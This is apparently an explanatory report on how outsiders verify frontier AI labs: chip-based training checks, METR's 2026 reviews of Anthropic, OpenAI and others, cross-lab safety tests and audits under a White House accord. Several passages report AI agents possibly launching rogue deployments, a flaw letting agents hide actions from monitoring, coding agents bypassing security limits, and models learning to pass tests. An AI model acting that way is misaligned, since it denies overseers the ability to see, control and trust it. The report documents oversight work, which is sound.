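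4. They repeat a few short stretches of the training to check that the log is true.

The inspectors don't need to repeat the whole run, because a lab that faked part of the log couldn't know which part they would test. But the method works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, since a lab could train a forbidden model on hidden ones.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent approaches to verification, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. Three use technology built into the chips or attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The researchers warned that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to break it.

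| What an inspector wants to know | Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, permits and power use | In use, with large gaps |
| Whether a lab controls its models | Evaluators with inside access | In use at a few American labs, on terms they negotiate |
| Where exported chips are | Chips exchange timed signals with known servers | Early; Nvidia described optional software in late 2025 |
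| What the chips are computing | Saved training records and attached monitoring devices | Mostly research |
| Whether a secret project exists | Reports from staff | Some legal protection, but no international body |

A company or government could start using the first two methods now, but neither method can prove that a rival has stopped a particular kind of research. Proving that would require reliable checks on what the rival's chips are computing.

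Some promises are also too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests. An inspector might one day confirm that a lab stayed under a chip limit, but can't yet confirm that its model is safe.

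### What evaluators found inside the labs

METR examined several leading labs in 2026 with their consent. The terms varied a great deal.

| Subject of the review | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents inside four companies | Their best internal models, including raw reasoning, and private data | Companies could redact private facts or leave without explanation |
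| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Internal code, documents and some staff | A public summary only, with redactions METR could not disclose |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review, but redacted nothing |
| The pace of Anthropic's research | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, and METR could say so |

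The first review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to stop.

METR disclosed that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it accepted some redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. Any company could have left silently before approving the release of its private information. All four stayed, but if a fifth had joined and withdrawn, the public might not know.

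METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They worked under escort on computers that never left the building. According to The Straits Times, they found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and a possible way for its coding agents to get around security limits. An outsider could hardly have found these from published documents. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this. The company received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary of it.

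METR has also criticised Anthropic after seeing its private reports. In March, METR (2026) thought most of the company's evidence on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly presented. In May, METR (2026) found that another report, on the risks of AI doing AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models that summer was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

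The most revealing case is METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the increase. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

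This is the kind of information that Musk's circle wanted about DeepMind in 2018, and METR got it by asking. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His reasoning closely resembles Coe and Vaynman's, although a company that only wanted to protect its profits could give the same reason.

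Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. It might have reached that conclusion anyway, but METR's findings would have made the opposite conclusion hard to defend.

Anthropic has agreed to better terms under a separate arrangement with METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access like that of employees. Six people have company computers and office space, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute, but it can't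 veto METR's findings. Other evaluators get less access, and some still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Independence is harder to guarantee. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though the labs give it free use of their models. A lab can still choose its evaluators and decline to invite a critical one back. IAEA inspectors depend less on a government's goodwill, because a treaty gives the agency its right to inspect.

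### When labs test each other

Competitors can also examine each other openly. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including developing biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

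Both labs published results favorable to their competitor despite having a commercial reason to embarrass each other, which makes the findings more credible. The exercise also continued through a dispute. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

The method doesn't reveal what a covert watcher most wants to know, because the labs tested models that customers could already use. Neither lab showed the other its training methods, its internal security or an unreleased model. They would probably need an intermediary to do so, since a competitor's engineers can't forget what they have seen.

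### The audits due under the White House accord

The largest American effort to bring outsiders into the labs is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no dates for these commitments, but the companies agreed on some dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

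By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

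Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* on 6 December that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.
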